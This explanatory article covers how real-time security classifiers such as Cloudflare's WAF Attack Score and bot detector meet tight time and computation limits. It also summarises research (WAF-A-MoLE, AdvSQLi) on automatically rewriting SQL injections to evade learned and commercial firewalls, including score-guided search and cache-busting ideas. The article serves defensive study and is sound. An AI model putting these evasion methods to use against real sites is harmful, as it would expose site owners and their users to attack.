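# Real-time security classifiers at internet scale: how limits on time and computation make them exploitable

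## What an inline classifier is and why it cannot wait

A security classifier is a program that labels items such as web requests, domain names, emails or files as harmless or malicious. Many current classifiers use a machine-learning model, trained on past examples, to score each new item. An inline classifier sits in the path of the traffic or file, and the item cannot go on until the classifier returns a verdict. Web firewalls, filtering DNS resolvers, mail services and antivirus products all contain inline classifiers, and the largest of these systems classify millions of items a second.

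An inline classifier has to return its verdict quickly because somebody is usually waiting for it. The deadline limits how much of an item the classifier can read, how much it can store about earlier items and how much it can compute. An attacker who knows or guesses these limits can put the malicious part where the classifier does not check.

### One page visit

Suppose someone clicks a link to an unfamiliar site and then downloads a program from it. The browser first needs the site's numerical address, so it sends the site's name to a DNS resolver, a server that looks up addresses in the Domain Name System. A filtering resolver checks the name before it answers. If its classifier labels the name as phishing, for example, the resolver withholds the real address and the browser never connects to the site.

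Once the browser has the site's address, it sends a web request. Many sites place a proxy in front of their own server, often one run by a company such as Cloudflare. The proxy contains a web application firewall (WAF), a filter that inspects web requests before they reach the site. The resolver protected the visitor, but the WAF protects the site from visitors, who may be bots or may have hidden a database command in a form field. Loading one page can take dozens of requests for images, scripts and other files, and the WAF checks every request that reaches the proxy.

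Finally, the browser or an antivirus product scans the downloaded file before the visitor can open it. If the same file had come by email, the mail provider would probably have scanned it before delivery. A person who has just spent ten seconds downloading an installer will accept another second for a scan, but nobody would accept an extra second on each of the dozens of requests needed to load a page.

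### Deciding now or reading the logs later

Network engineers distinguished between inline and passive detectors long before machine learning became common in intrusion detection. Traffic has to pass through an inline sensor, and the main reason to install one, according to InformIT's *Introduction to Network-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, is that it can block an attack. A passive sensor receives a copy of the traffic, so it adds no delay and its analysis has no time limit, but the original traffic goes through without waiting for the result.

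Offline analysis works on logs or stored files, sometimes hours after the event, and has most of the advantages that an inline classifier lacks. It can compare one request with everything else the same client did that day, run a suspicious file in an isolated test machine, or send the case to an analyst. Some detectors of data theft over DNS work offline on logs. The findings help block later attacks and clean up after the current one, but they come too late to stop a request that the server has already answered.

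The same detection can run inline or after the request has been forwarded. Cloudflare's *Always-on detections* (2026) describes attack signatures that run on every request of a participating customer. If the customer has no rule that blocks requests based on a signature, Cloudflare can run the detection after forwarding the request to the site's server, which adds no delay for the visitor. Once the customer adds a blocking rule, the detection runs inline and may slow the request.

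Waiting also provides evidence that does not exist when the request arrives. Cloudflare is developing a second kind of detection that examines the site's response as well as the request. A request that contains a fragment of database code might be an attack or a researcher's harmless test. An attack probably failed if the server replies with an error and probably worked if it returns a list of usernames. Cloudflare expects far fewer false alarms from this method. By the time there is a response to inspect, however, the server has already executed the request, and a filter can only stop the response from leaving. Cloudflare plans to let customers block responses, but at first the results will go only into its analytics.

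### Latency, throughput and the slowest cases

Latency is the time one decision takes, and throughput is the number of decisions a system makes per second. A latency budget is the time a system can spend on one decision before it harms the service. Cloudflare's bot detector scores every request with several machine-learning models and has demanding targets for both latency and throughput (Cloudflare, 2023). Each new check requires more computation, and the added time accumulates.

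Improving throughput can increase latency. Machine-learning libraries often work most efficiently when they score items in batches, but the first request in a batch has to wait for the others to arrive. Cloudflare considered that delay undesirable, so it adapted its scoring code to take one request at a time.

An average doesn't show how long the slowest requests take, so engineers also measure tail latency. MIT's *Recitation 8* defines this as the slowest responses in a distribution, often those at the 99th or 99.9th percentile. (Ninety-nine requests in a hundred finish within the 99th-percentile time.) In a separate account of its bot detector, Cloudflare reports how long one step took, fetching the stored statistics that the models use as input. Before a redesign, the median fetch took 532 microseconds, the 99th percentile was 9,510 microseconds, and the 99.9th was 16,000, about thirty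 times the median.

At 10 million requests a second, the slowest 1% amounts to 100,000 requests each second. More than 1% of page visits are affected, because a single page can need many requests. If a page needs 100 requests and each has an independent 1% chance of being slow, about 63% of page visits include at least one slow request.

Some of those fetches timed out, which left the models without some of their inputs. Cloudflare reports that this made both false positives and false negatives more likely for the affected requests. A classifier that is accurate in testing can therefore do worse in service, even if the model hasn't changed. The redesign removed these timeouts.

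### Little's law and the cost of a slower model

Hardware sets a limit of its own, quite apart from the patience of users. The relevant formula is Little's law, a theorem about queues that the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961:

L = λW

Here L is the average number of items in the system, λ (lambda) is the average rate at which items arrive, and W is the average time an item spends inside. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) gives a short proof. Suppose N items arrive during a period of length T that starts and ends with an empty system, and let A be the total time they spend in the system. The average number present is then A/T, the arrival rate is N/T and the average time per item is A/N. Multiplying the last two gives A/T, so L = λW. Little explains that this works because an item in the queue counts towards the number present and accumulates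 waiting time at the same moment. The proof holds for any order of service, and the arrival rate can vary over the day.

Cloudflare averages more than 46 million requests a second. At 10 million requests a second, a classifier that takes 1 millisecond per request has 10,000,000 × 0.001 = 10,000 requests in progress at any moment. If each request occupies a processor core for the whole millisecond, the classifier keeps 10,000 cores busy. A better model that needs 100 milliseconds per request would keep a million cores busy. Fewer cores are needed when requests spend part of their time waiting for data, since a core can work on another request in the meantime, but the total amount of computation stays the same.

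Any two of the three quantities determine the third, which Little considers the law's most common and most valuable use. An operator with 10,000 cores and 10 million requests a second has 1 millisecond of computing time per request. A visitor would hardly notice a 20-millisecond delay, but the operator would need 200,000 cores to take that long on every request. If traffic doubles but the number of cores doesn't, the time per request must halve or a queue will grow.

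Designers stay within the budget by leaving work out. They can set an inspection limit, the maximum amount of a request or file that the system reads before deciding. For a network connection, they can set an observation window, the number of packets or length of time the classifier observes before deciding. They can also build a cascade, in which simple checks decide which items get more demanding ones, or keep an allowlist of items that they trust in advance and exempt from checks or alerts. Reading the input in a simplified way also saves time, but it risks a parser mismatch, in which the filter and the protected application read the same bytes differently. These shortcuts are sensible, but each can let a malicious item escape the full check.

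### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

A classifier typically produces a score, such as a number between 0 and 1 where higher means more suspicious. The system blocks or reports any item that scores above a set threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also stops more harmless traffic. Some products reverse the scale and block items that score below the threshold.

Two measures describe the resulting errors, and people often confuse them. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are malicious. Even with a false positive rate of 0.1%, precision can be low if attacks are rare.

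Of the 10 million requests a second, suppose that 1 in 10,000 is malicious. That makes 1,000 malicious requests and 9,999,000 harmless ones. A classifier that detects 99% of attacks flags 990 of the malicious requests. At a false positive rate of 0.1% it also flags 9,999 harmless ones. Precision is therefore 990 / (990 + 9,999), or 9%: ten out of eleven flagged requests are innocent. In general, with base rate p (the share of all items that are malicious), detection rate D and false positive rate F,

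precision = pD / (pD + (1 − p)F).

The detection rate hardly matters in this range. A perfect classifier that caught all 1,000 attacks would still have a precision of only 9.1% if its false positive rate stayed at 0.1%. Reducing false positives matters a great deal:

| False positive rate | False alarms per second | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99,990 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 9,999 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 50% |
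| 0.001% | 100 | 91% |
| 0.0001% | 10 | 99% |

To reach 90% precision, then, the false positive rate has to fall to about 0.001%, or one harmless request in 100,000. Precision also depends on the share of requests that are malicious. During a large attack, when perhaps 1 request in 100 is malicious, the same classifier with its 0.1% false positive rate reaches 91% precision. A vendor's precision figure is therefore of very little use to a customer without the mix of traffic it was measured on.

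Stefan Axelsson is largely responsible for bringing this argument into computer security. His 2000 paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, begins with a medical example. A test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and 1 person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick. Most people guess a much higher chance because they ignore the base rate.

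Axelsson then imagined a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. The chance that a given record belongs to an intrusion is therefore 2 in 100,000. With perfect detection and a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about two-thirds of alarms are real. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, the share is 58%. If the false alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, the share drops to around 2%. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits an intrusion detector's usefulness more than the ability to recognise attacks does.

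Axelsson compared this requirement with published tests and found that several detectors had false alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high. Detectors that look for unusual behaviour did worst, while some that look for known attacks came close to the target. Axelsson acknowledged that the scenario's base rate was an assumption, and the tests were few and hard to compare. The formula does not depend on either, so anyone with a measured base rate can use it in place of the assumed one.

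Ten years later, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked in *Outside the Closed World* why operators rarely used machine learning to find intrusions despite so much published research on it. They focused mainly on anomaly detection, which learns a profile of normal traffic and reports deviations from it. They argued that intrusion detection differs from the tasks where machine learning had succeeded. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses almost nothing, but a false alarm in intrusion detection takes up an analyst's time and a miss can mean a break-in. Normal network traffic also varies enormously, good training data are scarce, and sound evaluation is difficult. They called another problem the semantic gap, meaning that the detector reports something unusual but a person still has to work out whether it is an attack.

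Deployments of machine learning in security are no longer scarce. At Cloudflare, machine learning supplies the final bot score for more than 72% of requests. This figure does not refute the argument about rare attacks, because bots are an easier problem than break-ins: automated traffic is common, so the base rate is higher. The US standards agency NIST (2025) still lists the need for very low false positive and false negative rates as a particular challenge for machine learning in security, and adds that trying to achieve both makes models more susceptible to attack.

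A false alarm in an inline system affects a user immediately. TechTarget's *The basics of network intrusion prevention systems* notes that false positives in a blocking system stop harmless traffic. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the service in the example would turn away 9,999 legitimate requests a second, or about 864 million a day. No operator would accept that, so operators choose a threshold that blocks less, which lets more attacks through. An attacker may need only one malicious request to succeed, and even at 99% detection, ten get through every second.

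### Why a person cannot check each verdict

Having human analysts review uncertain verdicts would take too many people and delay visitors too long. Suppose an analyst needs 30 seconds per flagged request. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the classifier flags about 11,000 requests a second, so by Little's law 330,000 analysts would have to be at work at every moment. At 0.001%, the number would still be about 3,300. Every flagged visitor would also wait at least half a minute for a page.

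The analysts would also stop paying attention. Axelsson found no experiments on operators of intrusion detectors and relied instead on studies of power stations, mills and ships. Those studies suggested that by the time half of all alarms are false, most operators have stopped trusting the device.

People therefore work outside the traffic path, writing rules, choosing thresholds and examining logs. They often run a new firewall rule in log mode, where it records matches without blocking anything, until someone has checked that it does not match legitimate traffic. Cloudflare calls this process "manual, slow and error-prone". Cloudflare's *WAF Release* (2026), a change log from October, records the switch from log to block for a new rule against a flaw in F5 BIG-IP, a family of network appliances.

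This care can leave sites exposed when attackers are already using a flaw. On 18 November 2026, Cloudflare issued six emergency rules for the Java4Shell vulnerability. Releasebot's *Application Security Updates & Release Notes* (2026) records that the rules were in log mode by default because of the risk of false positives. On sites that kept the default, the new rules logged matching requests but did not block them.

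### Evasion

Evasion means changing a malicious item so that it still works but the classifier labels it harmless. In the best-known research examples, a change too small for people to see makes a model mislabel a photograph. Changes to security data are more constrained, because an altered program still has to run and an altered web request still has to have its effect on the server. But file formats and web protocols allow many changes that don't break an item, and a filter that reads only part of the item leaves room for more.

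Researchers classify attacks by what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters and can calculate which changes will lower the score. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't know the parameters but can often submit items and watch what happens. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as which features of a file the model measures. NIST regards black-box attacks as the most practical, since they need only the access that ordinary users have, while white-box tests show how a system holds up in the worst case.

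Knowledge of the system around a model can be as useful to an attacker as knowledge of the model itself. Someone who learns from a product's manual that the firewall reads only the beginning of a request does not need to know any of the model's parameters to evade it. Attackers can also target the time budget. NIST lists energy-latency attacks, which interfere with a model's availability and require only the ability to send it queries.

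### Three ways to fail

An inline classifier sometimes crashes, runs out of capacity or receives a broken update. Traffic keeps arriving when this happens, so the operator has to decide beforehand how to handle it. A system that fails open lets traffic through unchecked, which keeps the service running but allows anyone who can overload the classifier to bypass it. A system that fails closed blocks whatever it cannot check. This stops attackers, but it also stops legitimate users, so a fault in the classifier causes an outage of the site.

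A system that fails stale keeps running on its last working configuration. This works particularly well after a bad update, because the previous rules and model were fine a few minutes earlier and most attacks have not changed since. It does not help when processor time runs short, and the system goes without the protection the failed update was supposed to add.

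## How Cloudflare scores web requests in under a millisecond

WAF Attack Score is a machine-learning classifier in Cloudflare's web application firewall. It scores each request from 1 (almost certainly an attack) to 99 (probably clean). Cloudflare launched it in March 2022 to catch attacks that get past its hand-written rules. Those rules match known patterns, so a small change to an attack can break the match. After a flaw in Log4j, a widely used Java logging library, became public, Cloudflare's analysts had to keep updating the rules for a few days as attackers varied their requests.

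The classifier itself blocks nothing. Customers write their own rules that block requests below a score they choose.

### From request to score

Cloudflare's *Making WAF ML models go brrr* (2024) divides the scoring of a request into five steps. The system takes the raw request, normalises it, converts it into a list of numbers, runs a model on the numbers and outputs a score.

Normalisation converts different spellings of the same content into one form. For example, a server treats `%3D` in a web address as an equals sign. According to Cloudflare's product documentation, *WAF attack score*, the system decodes this URL encoding anywhere in the request. It also decodes JavaScript's Unicode escapes and Base64, which represents arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Without normalisation, an attacker could change nearly every byte of an attack by encoding it.

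The model scores the address, headers and body of a request separately, so that an analyst can tell which of them contained the suspicious content. It also gives separate scores for three kinds of attack: SQL injection, which hides a database command in the input; cross-site scripting, which plants a script that runs in another visitor's browser; and remote code execution, which makes the server run the attacker's commands. The overall score combines these three scores but is not simply their sum.

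Cloudflare labels scores up to 20 "attack" and scores from 21 to 50 "likely attack". It recommends starting by blocking scores of 20 or less. It advises against blocking everything below 50 because the "likely attack" range can include legitimate requests. A customer who wants a higher threshold can restrict the rule to one part of the site or also require a suspicious bot score.

### Counting three-byte sequences

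A request body can be 50 bytes long or 50,000, but the model takes the same number of inputs every time. Cloudflare therefore turns each body into a vector, a list of numbers, whose length is fixed. A program slides a three-byte window along the text, one byte at a time, and looks up each three-byte sequence in a vocabulary. Each vocabulary entry has its own place in the vector, and the program adds 1 to the number there whenever that sequence occurs.

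Take `q=banana&page=2`, which could be the end of a web address for the second page of search results for "banana". It has 15 bytes and therefore 13 windows:

`q=b`, `=ba`, `ban`, `ana`, `nan`, `ana`, `na&`, `a&p`, `&pa`, `pag`, `age`, `ge=`, `e=2`

The sequence `ana` occurs twice, so its place in the vector holds a 2. Each of the other eleven sequences gets a 1 if it is in the vocabulary. Sequences outside the vocabulary all share one counter. If `nan` and `ge=` were missing from the vocabulary, that counter would hold a 2, and the vector would not show which two sequences it had counted.

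The program also counts the windows in a second version of the text, in which it replaces every run of lowercase letters with a single `#`. The example becomes `#=#&#=2`, which has five windows: `#=#`, `=#&`, `#&#`, `&#=` and `#=2`. This version has its own vocabulary and unknown-sequence counter. `name=alice&id=2` produces the same five counts because it differs from the example only in its words. Ignoring the words helps because injected code often has distinctive punctuation, whatever names the attacker uses.

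Cloudflare's 1,000-byte sample body needs 1,469 lookups. The original text accounts for 998 of them, which leaves 471 for the shortened version.

The vector then goes into the model. Cloudflare's profile of the model shows mainly the operations of a neural network, which multiplies its inputs by tables of learned weights. A last step called softmax typically turns the results into probabilities for the possible classes. Cloudflare's *Improving the accuracy of our machine learning WAF* (2022) explains that the requirements of a production firewall limited the team to relatively simple and lightweight models.

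The vector always has the same length, so the model's calculation takes about the same time for every request, and only the counting takes longer for longer requests. Before the optimisations of 2024, the model took between 246 and 248 microseconds on each of four test inputs, which ranged from 44 to 9,482 bytes.

### The optimisations of 2024

Counting was originally about as slow as the model on a long body. The program used a hash map, a general-purpose lookup structure, and spent 62% of its counting time on lookups. Another 18.5% went on replacing lowercase letters. Cloudflare's engineers tried four improvements in turn, and timed them on a laptop:

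| Method | 1,000-byte body (µs) | 9,482-byte body (µs) |
|---|---|---|
| Hash map | 28.2 | 248.5 |
| Aho-Corasick search | 16.5 | 129.6 |
| Vocabulary compiled into the program | 13.1 | 113.0 |
| Letter replacement in the same pass | 5.5 | 51.0 |
| Direct table lookup | 2.3 | 21.5 |

Aho-Corasick is an algorithm that finds every vocabulary entry in one pass through the text. The engineers then improved on it by writing the vocabulary as one long `match` statement in Rust and letting the compiler optimise it. Next, they sped up the letter replacement by substituting each `#` during counting instead of first building a second copy of the text.

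The final method avoids comparisons because they can waste work. A processor predicts the result of each comparison so it can start the next instructions early, and it has to discard that work when the prediction is wrong. The engineers instead used the three bytes to calculate a position in a table and read the answer there. Tables for every possible three-byte sequence would have needed 64 MB. Including only byte values that occur in the vocabulary reduced this to about 500 KB, small enough for the processor's built-in fast memory. The engineers also made the loop process six windows at a time.

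Speeding up the model required less new engineering. Cloudflare runs it with TensorFlow Lite, a software library for running small models. The company had compiled the library without support for instructions that multiply several numbers at once. Enabling that support cut the model's running time from 246 to 130 microseconds. A newer version of the library reduced it to 115 microseconds, and XNNPACK, a set of faster routines for the same arithmetic, reduced it to 56.

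These changes make the same calculation faster, so they shouldn't cost any accuracy. Cloudflare introduced them in stages and measured the average total time per request in production. The last column applies Little's law to Cloudflare's average of 9.5 million scored requests a second:

| Change | Before (µs) | After (µs) | Cores busy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster multiplication | 1,519 | 884 | 8,400 |
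| Newer library, XNNPACK and faster counting | 932 | 552 | 5,200 |
| Cache of recent verdicts | 552 | 275 | 2,600 |

The average rose from 884 to 932 microseconds between the first two stages because more customers were using the product months later. At the original 1,519 microseconds, the classifier would have kept about 14,400 cores busy. The saving of 11,800 cores is equivalent to the 32 years of processing time that Cloudflare says it saves every day.

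The production times are several times longer than expected from the laptop timings. One likely reason is that the model scores the parts of each request separately, so it runs more than once. Normalisation also takes time, and the servers may be slower than the laptop on a single calculation.

### The cache of recent verdicts

The last row of the table comes from reusing earlier results instead of running the model. Many requests repeat the same content. For example, millions of people use the same browser version, so their browsers send identical identification headers. Cloudflare found that addresses, headers and bodies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which a few items are extremely common and most are rare. Each server therefore keeps recent inputs and their results in memory. When the memory is full, the server discards the entry that has gone unused the longest.

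About 70% of lookups find a stored result. The cache does not make the classifier less accurate, because the model would calculate the same score for the same input. The average time fell by only half, not 70%. Even a successful lookup takes some time, and inputs missing from the cache may be longer than those in it.

An attacker could presumably slow down scoring by making every request unique, which only takes adding a random number to the address or a header. This is an inference from Cloudflare's averages, not something Cloudflare has reported. The cache would never help with such requests, so their average scoring time would return to at least the 552 microseconds measured before the cache existed, twice the current average. A flood of them would also push useful entries out of the cache, so ordinary visitors' requests would take longer to score too.

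A million unique requests a second would probably do modest damage, because they would occupy about 550 cores spread over data centres in more than 300 cities. But an operator who plans capacity from the average of 275 microseconds per request would have about half the cores needed for traffic that never repeats.

### What the counts leave out

The vector records how often each sequence occurs but not where. "do re do mi do fa" and "do mi do re do fa" contain the same three-byte sequences the same number of times, so their vectors are identical and the model must give them the same score, however well Cloudflare trains it. Some information about order survives because neighbouring windows overlap, so `ban` followed by `ana` implies `bana`. Over longer distances, the vector doesn't record whether a quotation mark came before or after the command it was meant to release, or whether two suspicious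 fragments were side by side or thousands of bytes apart.

The vocabulary causes a different kind of loss, because it contains only thousands of the roughly 16.8 million possible three-byte sequences. Cloudflare says of its lookup tables that it cares only about ASCII, the 128 characters that cover unaccented English letters, digits and common punctuation. A comment in Japanese or Arabic consists mostly of other bytes, so nearly all of its sequences would share the counters for unknown sequences. This may matter little for detection, since attack commands are usually written in ASCII.

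The classifier also scores each request without using earlier ones, so if a client sent the same probe a hundred times, the last would get the same score as the first. The firewall also limits how much of a long request body it reads, and anything past that limit doesn't affect the score.

Cloudflare tried to make up for a simple model with better training data. For the launch version, the team trained the model on traffic labelled by the existing rules, plus artificial examples. Cloudflare acknowledges that the rules are likely to label unusual attacks as harmless, and those are the attacks the model is supposed to catch. Real examples of harmless traffic were also hard to collect, partly for privacy reasons.

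Cloudflare's engineers generated random strings, first from plain letters and digits, then from fragments of web addresses, scripts and SQL keywords. A random string is almost never a working attack, so they could safely label all of them harmless. To score these strings correctly, a model has to learn that a few suspicious fragments don't make an attack unless they are structured like one. The engineers also attached random strings to real attacks, to teach the model that adding harmless text to an attack doesn't make it safe.

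In Cloudflare's tests, this training raised the share of harmless samples that the model recognised as harmless from 17% to nearly 100%. On generated text that resembled JSON, XML or SQL, the false positive rate fell from between 2% and 100% to about 0.001%. With one attack per 10,000 requests, a rate that low would give a precision of around 90%. But Cloudflare measured that rate on random strings of the same kinds it had used in training. For its test data as a whole, Cloudflare reports that false positives fell by about 80% but doesn't give the rate. The main remaining false positives came from files of genuine SQL or JavaScript, as one would expect, since a developer's harmless script contains many of the same sequences as an injected one.

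Cloudflare also reports that padding hardly affects the score, and that the model catches a six-byte attack inside a 100-kilobyte string, which is impressive for a method based on counting. Only four of the string's roughly 100,000 windows lie entirely within those six bytes, so the model must give a few sequences a great deal of weight regardless of what surrounds them. However, Cloudflare used its own generators to make the padding in these tests. Padding that an attacker chooses specifically to raise the score would be a harder test.

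Cloudflare also credits the classifier with catching real attacks on Ivanti Connect Secure, a remote-access product, before the vulnerability became public. Measuring resemblance helps because new attacks often reuse pieces of old ones, and the counts can reveal those pieces before anyone has written a rule. But one success doesn't show how many other new attacks the classifier missed.

### The bot model

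Cloudflare's other large request classifier, its bot detector, uses CatBoost, an open-source library for models made of decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of tests to an item, such as whether a number exceeds a limit, and each result determines the next test. CatBoost adds up the outputs of many trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it. Running a tree takes only a few comparisons, so these models suit strict time limits.

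The early bot models used only facts about the current request, such as whether a certain header was present. Bots can easily fake these, so Cloudflare added features that summarise many requests over a sliding period of time, such as the number of different browser identifiers associated with some attribute of the request. Hundreds of different identifiers from what seems to be one source are suspicious, even if each request looks innocent on its own. WAF Attack Score doesn't use any comparable counts.

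The system has to keep statistics for tens of millions of keys, update them frequently and find the right ones while a visitor waits. Originally, the web server requested them from a separate program on the same machine through a socket, a channel for passing messages between programs. This step was slow and caused the timeouts that left some requests with incomplete features. In Cloudflare's benchmark, sending a message through such a socket and back took 5.6 microseconds, compared with 0.5 through a memory-mapped file, which several programs can read directly as if it were their own memory.

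Cloudflare switched to memory-mapped files and keeps two copies of the statistics. One program updates the spare copy while the web server reads from the current one, so neither has to wait for the other. The median fetch time fell to 9 microseconds, 59 times faster than before, and the 99.9th percentile fell to 29 microseconds, 551 times faster.

In a separate project, Cloudflare rewrote the code around the CatBoost models in Rust and stopped it from allocating new memory for each request. The median time for the whole bot module fell from 388 to 309 microseconds, and the 99th percentile from 940 to 813. The models had accounted for only about 15% of the delay that bot detection added, so collecting the data they use can evidently take longer than running them.

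Converting time into processor cores can overstate the savings. The faster fetch saves 523 microseconds on each of 46 million requests a second, which would equal 24,000 cores if a core were busy the whole time. Cloudflare reports freeing the equivalent of "thousands of CPU cores", which suggests a smaller number, presumably because requests had spent much of that time waiting. The conversion is more reliable for WAF Attack Score, where counting and multiplication keep the processor busy, but the figures of 14,400 and 2,600 cores are still estimates.

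Caching verdicts would also work less well for the bot model. The right score for a request depends on what else happened in the last few minutes, so a stored score can quickly become outdated.

### The system in 2026

Cloudflare's *Defend against frontier cyber models* (2026) gives WAF Attack Score a more prominent role than before, describing it as a layer in front of the traditional signature rules. Cloudflare had aimed to write and deploy a rule within 12 hours of the publication of a working attack. It no longer considers that fast enough now that attackers can use AI models to find flaws and rewrite attacks that a firewall has blocked.

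Cloudflare can calculate the WAF Attack Score and the bot score after forwarding a request, as it does with attack signatures, unless a blocking rule depends on them. Many scores therefore no longer delay requests, but calculating them still takes processor time, so the 2024 savings matter for every scored request.

According to Cloudflare's *Introducing Adaptive Intelligence*, the company now retrains the model behind its bot score continuously on live traffic, instead of updating it only with each new fixed version.

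The number of requests WAF Attack Score handles today is less certain. *How to Scale your Machine Learning Dragon!* (Correa, 2025), slides by a Cloudflare engineering manager, gives 84 million a second, almost nine times the previous year's 9.5 million. The higher figure probably describes Cloudflare's whole network, because the talk's abstract, *Detect malicious attacks at 84M RPS with ML under 500us* (Correa, 2025), uses it for Cloudflare's traffic in general, and *The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review* (Belson, 2025) puts the network's average at over 81 million. The slides also repeat the timings from 2024, and their headline saving of 286 years of processing time a day is the old saving per request multiplied by 84 million requests a second.

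The 9.5 million average is the last one that clearly refers to this classifier. Cloudflare said in June 2026 that it runs the model on every request, which could support the larger figure of 84 million requests a second. But according to its documentation, only Enterprise customers get the numeric scores, and only customers on the Business plan or above get the score's class, so "every request" may mean every request to those customers' sites. If the classifier did score 84 million requests a second at 275 microseconds each, it would need about 23,000 cores.

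Cloudflare has also begun to test the firewall with an automated attacker that adapts each request based on which earlier ones the firewall blocked or let through. Cloudflare's *We tested our own WAF with frontier AI models* (2026) reports that tests covering six categories of attack found gaps in detection.

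## Experiments that evade learned web firewalls

For years, researchers have been building automated attackers like the one Cloudflare now uses. Most of the published ones disguise SQL injections. They start with an attack that a firewall blocks and look for another way to write it that the firewall lets through.

### One command, many spellings

SQL, the language of most databases, allows many ways to write the same command. For example, `price < 10` means the same as `10 > price`. Databases also ignore capitalization in keywords, treat a line break like a space and skip comments. A programmer can write a number in decimal or hexadecimal, or add a condition that is always true. These changes can be combined and repeated, so the number of equivalent forms has no limit.

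A database parses `price < 10` and `10 > price` into the same comparison, but a classifier that counts surface features gets different inputs. If the features are three-byte sequences, like Cloudflare's, each version contains eight, and only three appear in both. A model can learn that two different sets of counts both belong to attacks, but only if its training data contain examples similar to each.

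### The search loop

*WAF-A-MoLE* (Demetrio, Costa and colleagues, 2020) describes a search program that exploits this weakness. The program makes random changes to an attack, choosing from seven kinds that should leave its effect intact. It submits the new versions to the classifier and keeps those that score as less malicious than the version they came from. It then repeats the process on the lowest-scoring version so far, until one falls below the blocking threshold. Older versions stay in the ranking, so the search can return to them if newer ones stop improving.

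The program evaded all nine learned classifiers in the experiment, starting from a simple injection that each had flagged with full confidence. For comparison, Demetrio and colleagues ran 100 searches that made the same kinds of changes without using the score. These random changes quickly lowered the score of WAF-Brain, a neural network that works on short runs of characters. They had almost no effect on four classifiers that represent a query as a graph of neighbouring words and symbols, which only the guided search evaded.

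The graph classifiers' resistance to evasion came with more false positives. The most resilient one flagged about 4.5% of harmless queries in the benchmark, far too many for a firewall that blocks whatever it flags. Breaking a query into SQL's words and symbols also takes more computation than reading characters. The experiment used artificial training data and one starting attack, so it showed that evasion was possible but not how often it would succeed.

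### What a score gives away

An attacker who can see a numeric score knows whether a change helped, even if the firewall still blocks the request. Suppose a firewall adds up points and blocks any request that scores 50 or more. An attack scores 90, and the attacker knows ten possible changes. Four of them remove 12 points each, and the other six add 12 each. Only the version with all four helpful changes and none of the others scores below 50.

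An attacker who can read the score tries each of the ten changes once, combines the four that helped and succeeds with the eleventh request. Without the score, the first ten requests all get the same refusal, so the attacker has to search the 1,023 possible combinations, which takes 512 attempts on average. Real firewalls usually let through more than one version, so attacks that rely on verdicts alone can be much faster than this.

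Cloudflare shows its scores to a site's owner but not to visitors. It also offers a histogram of scores for each type of attack to help customers choose a threshold. Because Cloudflare trains the model on traffic from its whole network, an attacker could presumably put their own site behind the firewall, study its scores and use the results to attack another site. Restricting numeric scores to Enterprise customers makes this more expensive.

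### Evading laboratory models

Qu, Ling and colleagues (2024), in *AdvSQLi*, built an attack program that works with or without a score. It parses the attack into a tree and replaces branches with equivalent ones according to a grammar. To choose among the replacements it uses Monte Carlo tree search, the method that AlphaGo used to choose moves in Go. For an option v′ that follows from state v, the program calculates

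Q(v′)/N(v′) + c√(2 ln N(v)/N(v′))

and explores the option with the highest value. Q is the total reward so far and N is the number of visits, so the first term is the average result. The second term is a bonus for options that the program has rarely tried, and c sets the size of the bonus.

Parsing matters because a careless change can break the attack. Qu and colleagues ran about 10,000 rewritten attacks against six vulnerable test services, and all of them still worked. The older tool, WAF-A-MoLE, replaces pieces of text without checking their grammatical role, and about half of its versions no longer worked after four steps. Its success rates can therefore include attacks that get past the firewall but do nothing.

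The laboratory targets included a convolutional network (CNN), which looks for short patterns of words, and an LSTM, a network that reads words in order. Qu and colleagues trained both on two public datasets, HPD and SIK. Without rewriting, the models missed at most 0.2% of attacks. The table shows the share of detected attacks that AdvSQLi could rewrite to evade them, at two false positive rates:

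| Model and dataset | Evaded at 1% false positives | Evaded at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| CNN, HPD | 26.5% | 34.9% |
| LSTM, HPD | 23.6% | 26.0% |
| CNN, SIK | 36.0% | 56.8% |
| LSTM, SIK | 78.8% | 91.4% |

Every model was easier to evade at the lower false positive rate, because the threshold is more lenient and the attacker doesn't have to lower the score as far. Even 0.1% is a hundred times the rate needed for 90% precision when one request in 10,000 is malicious, so a threshold suited to a large service would probably make these models even easier to evade.

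Attacks succeeded much more often with the score. Without it, random combinations of the same changes worked for only 27.5% of attacks against the LSTM in the bottom row at the 0.1% rate, even with up to 10,000 attempts.

### Evading cloud firewalls

Qu and colleagues also placed seven firewalls, one at a time, in front of a deliberately vulnerable site of their own. Six were commercial services and the seventh was ModSecurity, an open-source firewall, with the widely used OWASP Core Rule Set. The attack program learned only whether each request got through. These are the results for SIK attacks sent in an ordinary web address. The last column combines the first two:

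| Firewall | Missed without rewriting | Blocked attacks that rewriting got through | Total let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModSecurity | 3.3% | 10.9% | 14% |
| AWS | 8.2% | 14.4% | 21% |
| Wallarm | 6.5% | 33.9% | 38% |
| Cloudflare | 18.8% | 32.4% | 45% |
| Fortinet | 14.2% | 55.2% | 62% |
| Cyber Security Cloud | 37.1% | 70.3% | 81% |
| F5 | 45.1% | 79.6% | 89% |

The search was fast even with the score hidden. Against ModSecurity, the program needed about ten requests per successful attack, averaged over attacks that a random version of WAF-A-MoLE also disguised. WAF-A-MoLE usually needed about thirty. Against Cloudflare, guided search succeeded only slightly more often than random combinations (32.4% compared with 26.4%). The missing score may explain why guidance helped less than it did against the LSTM, but the targets were also very different.

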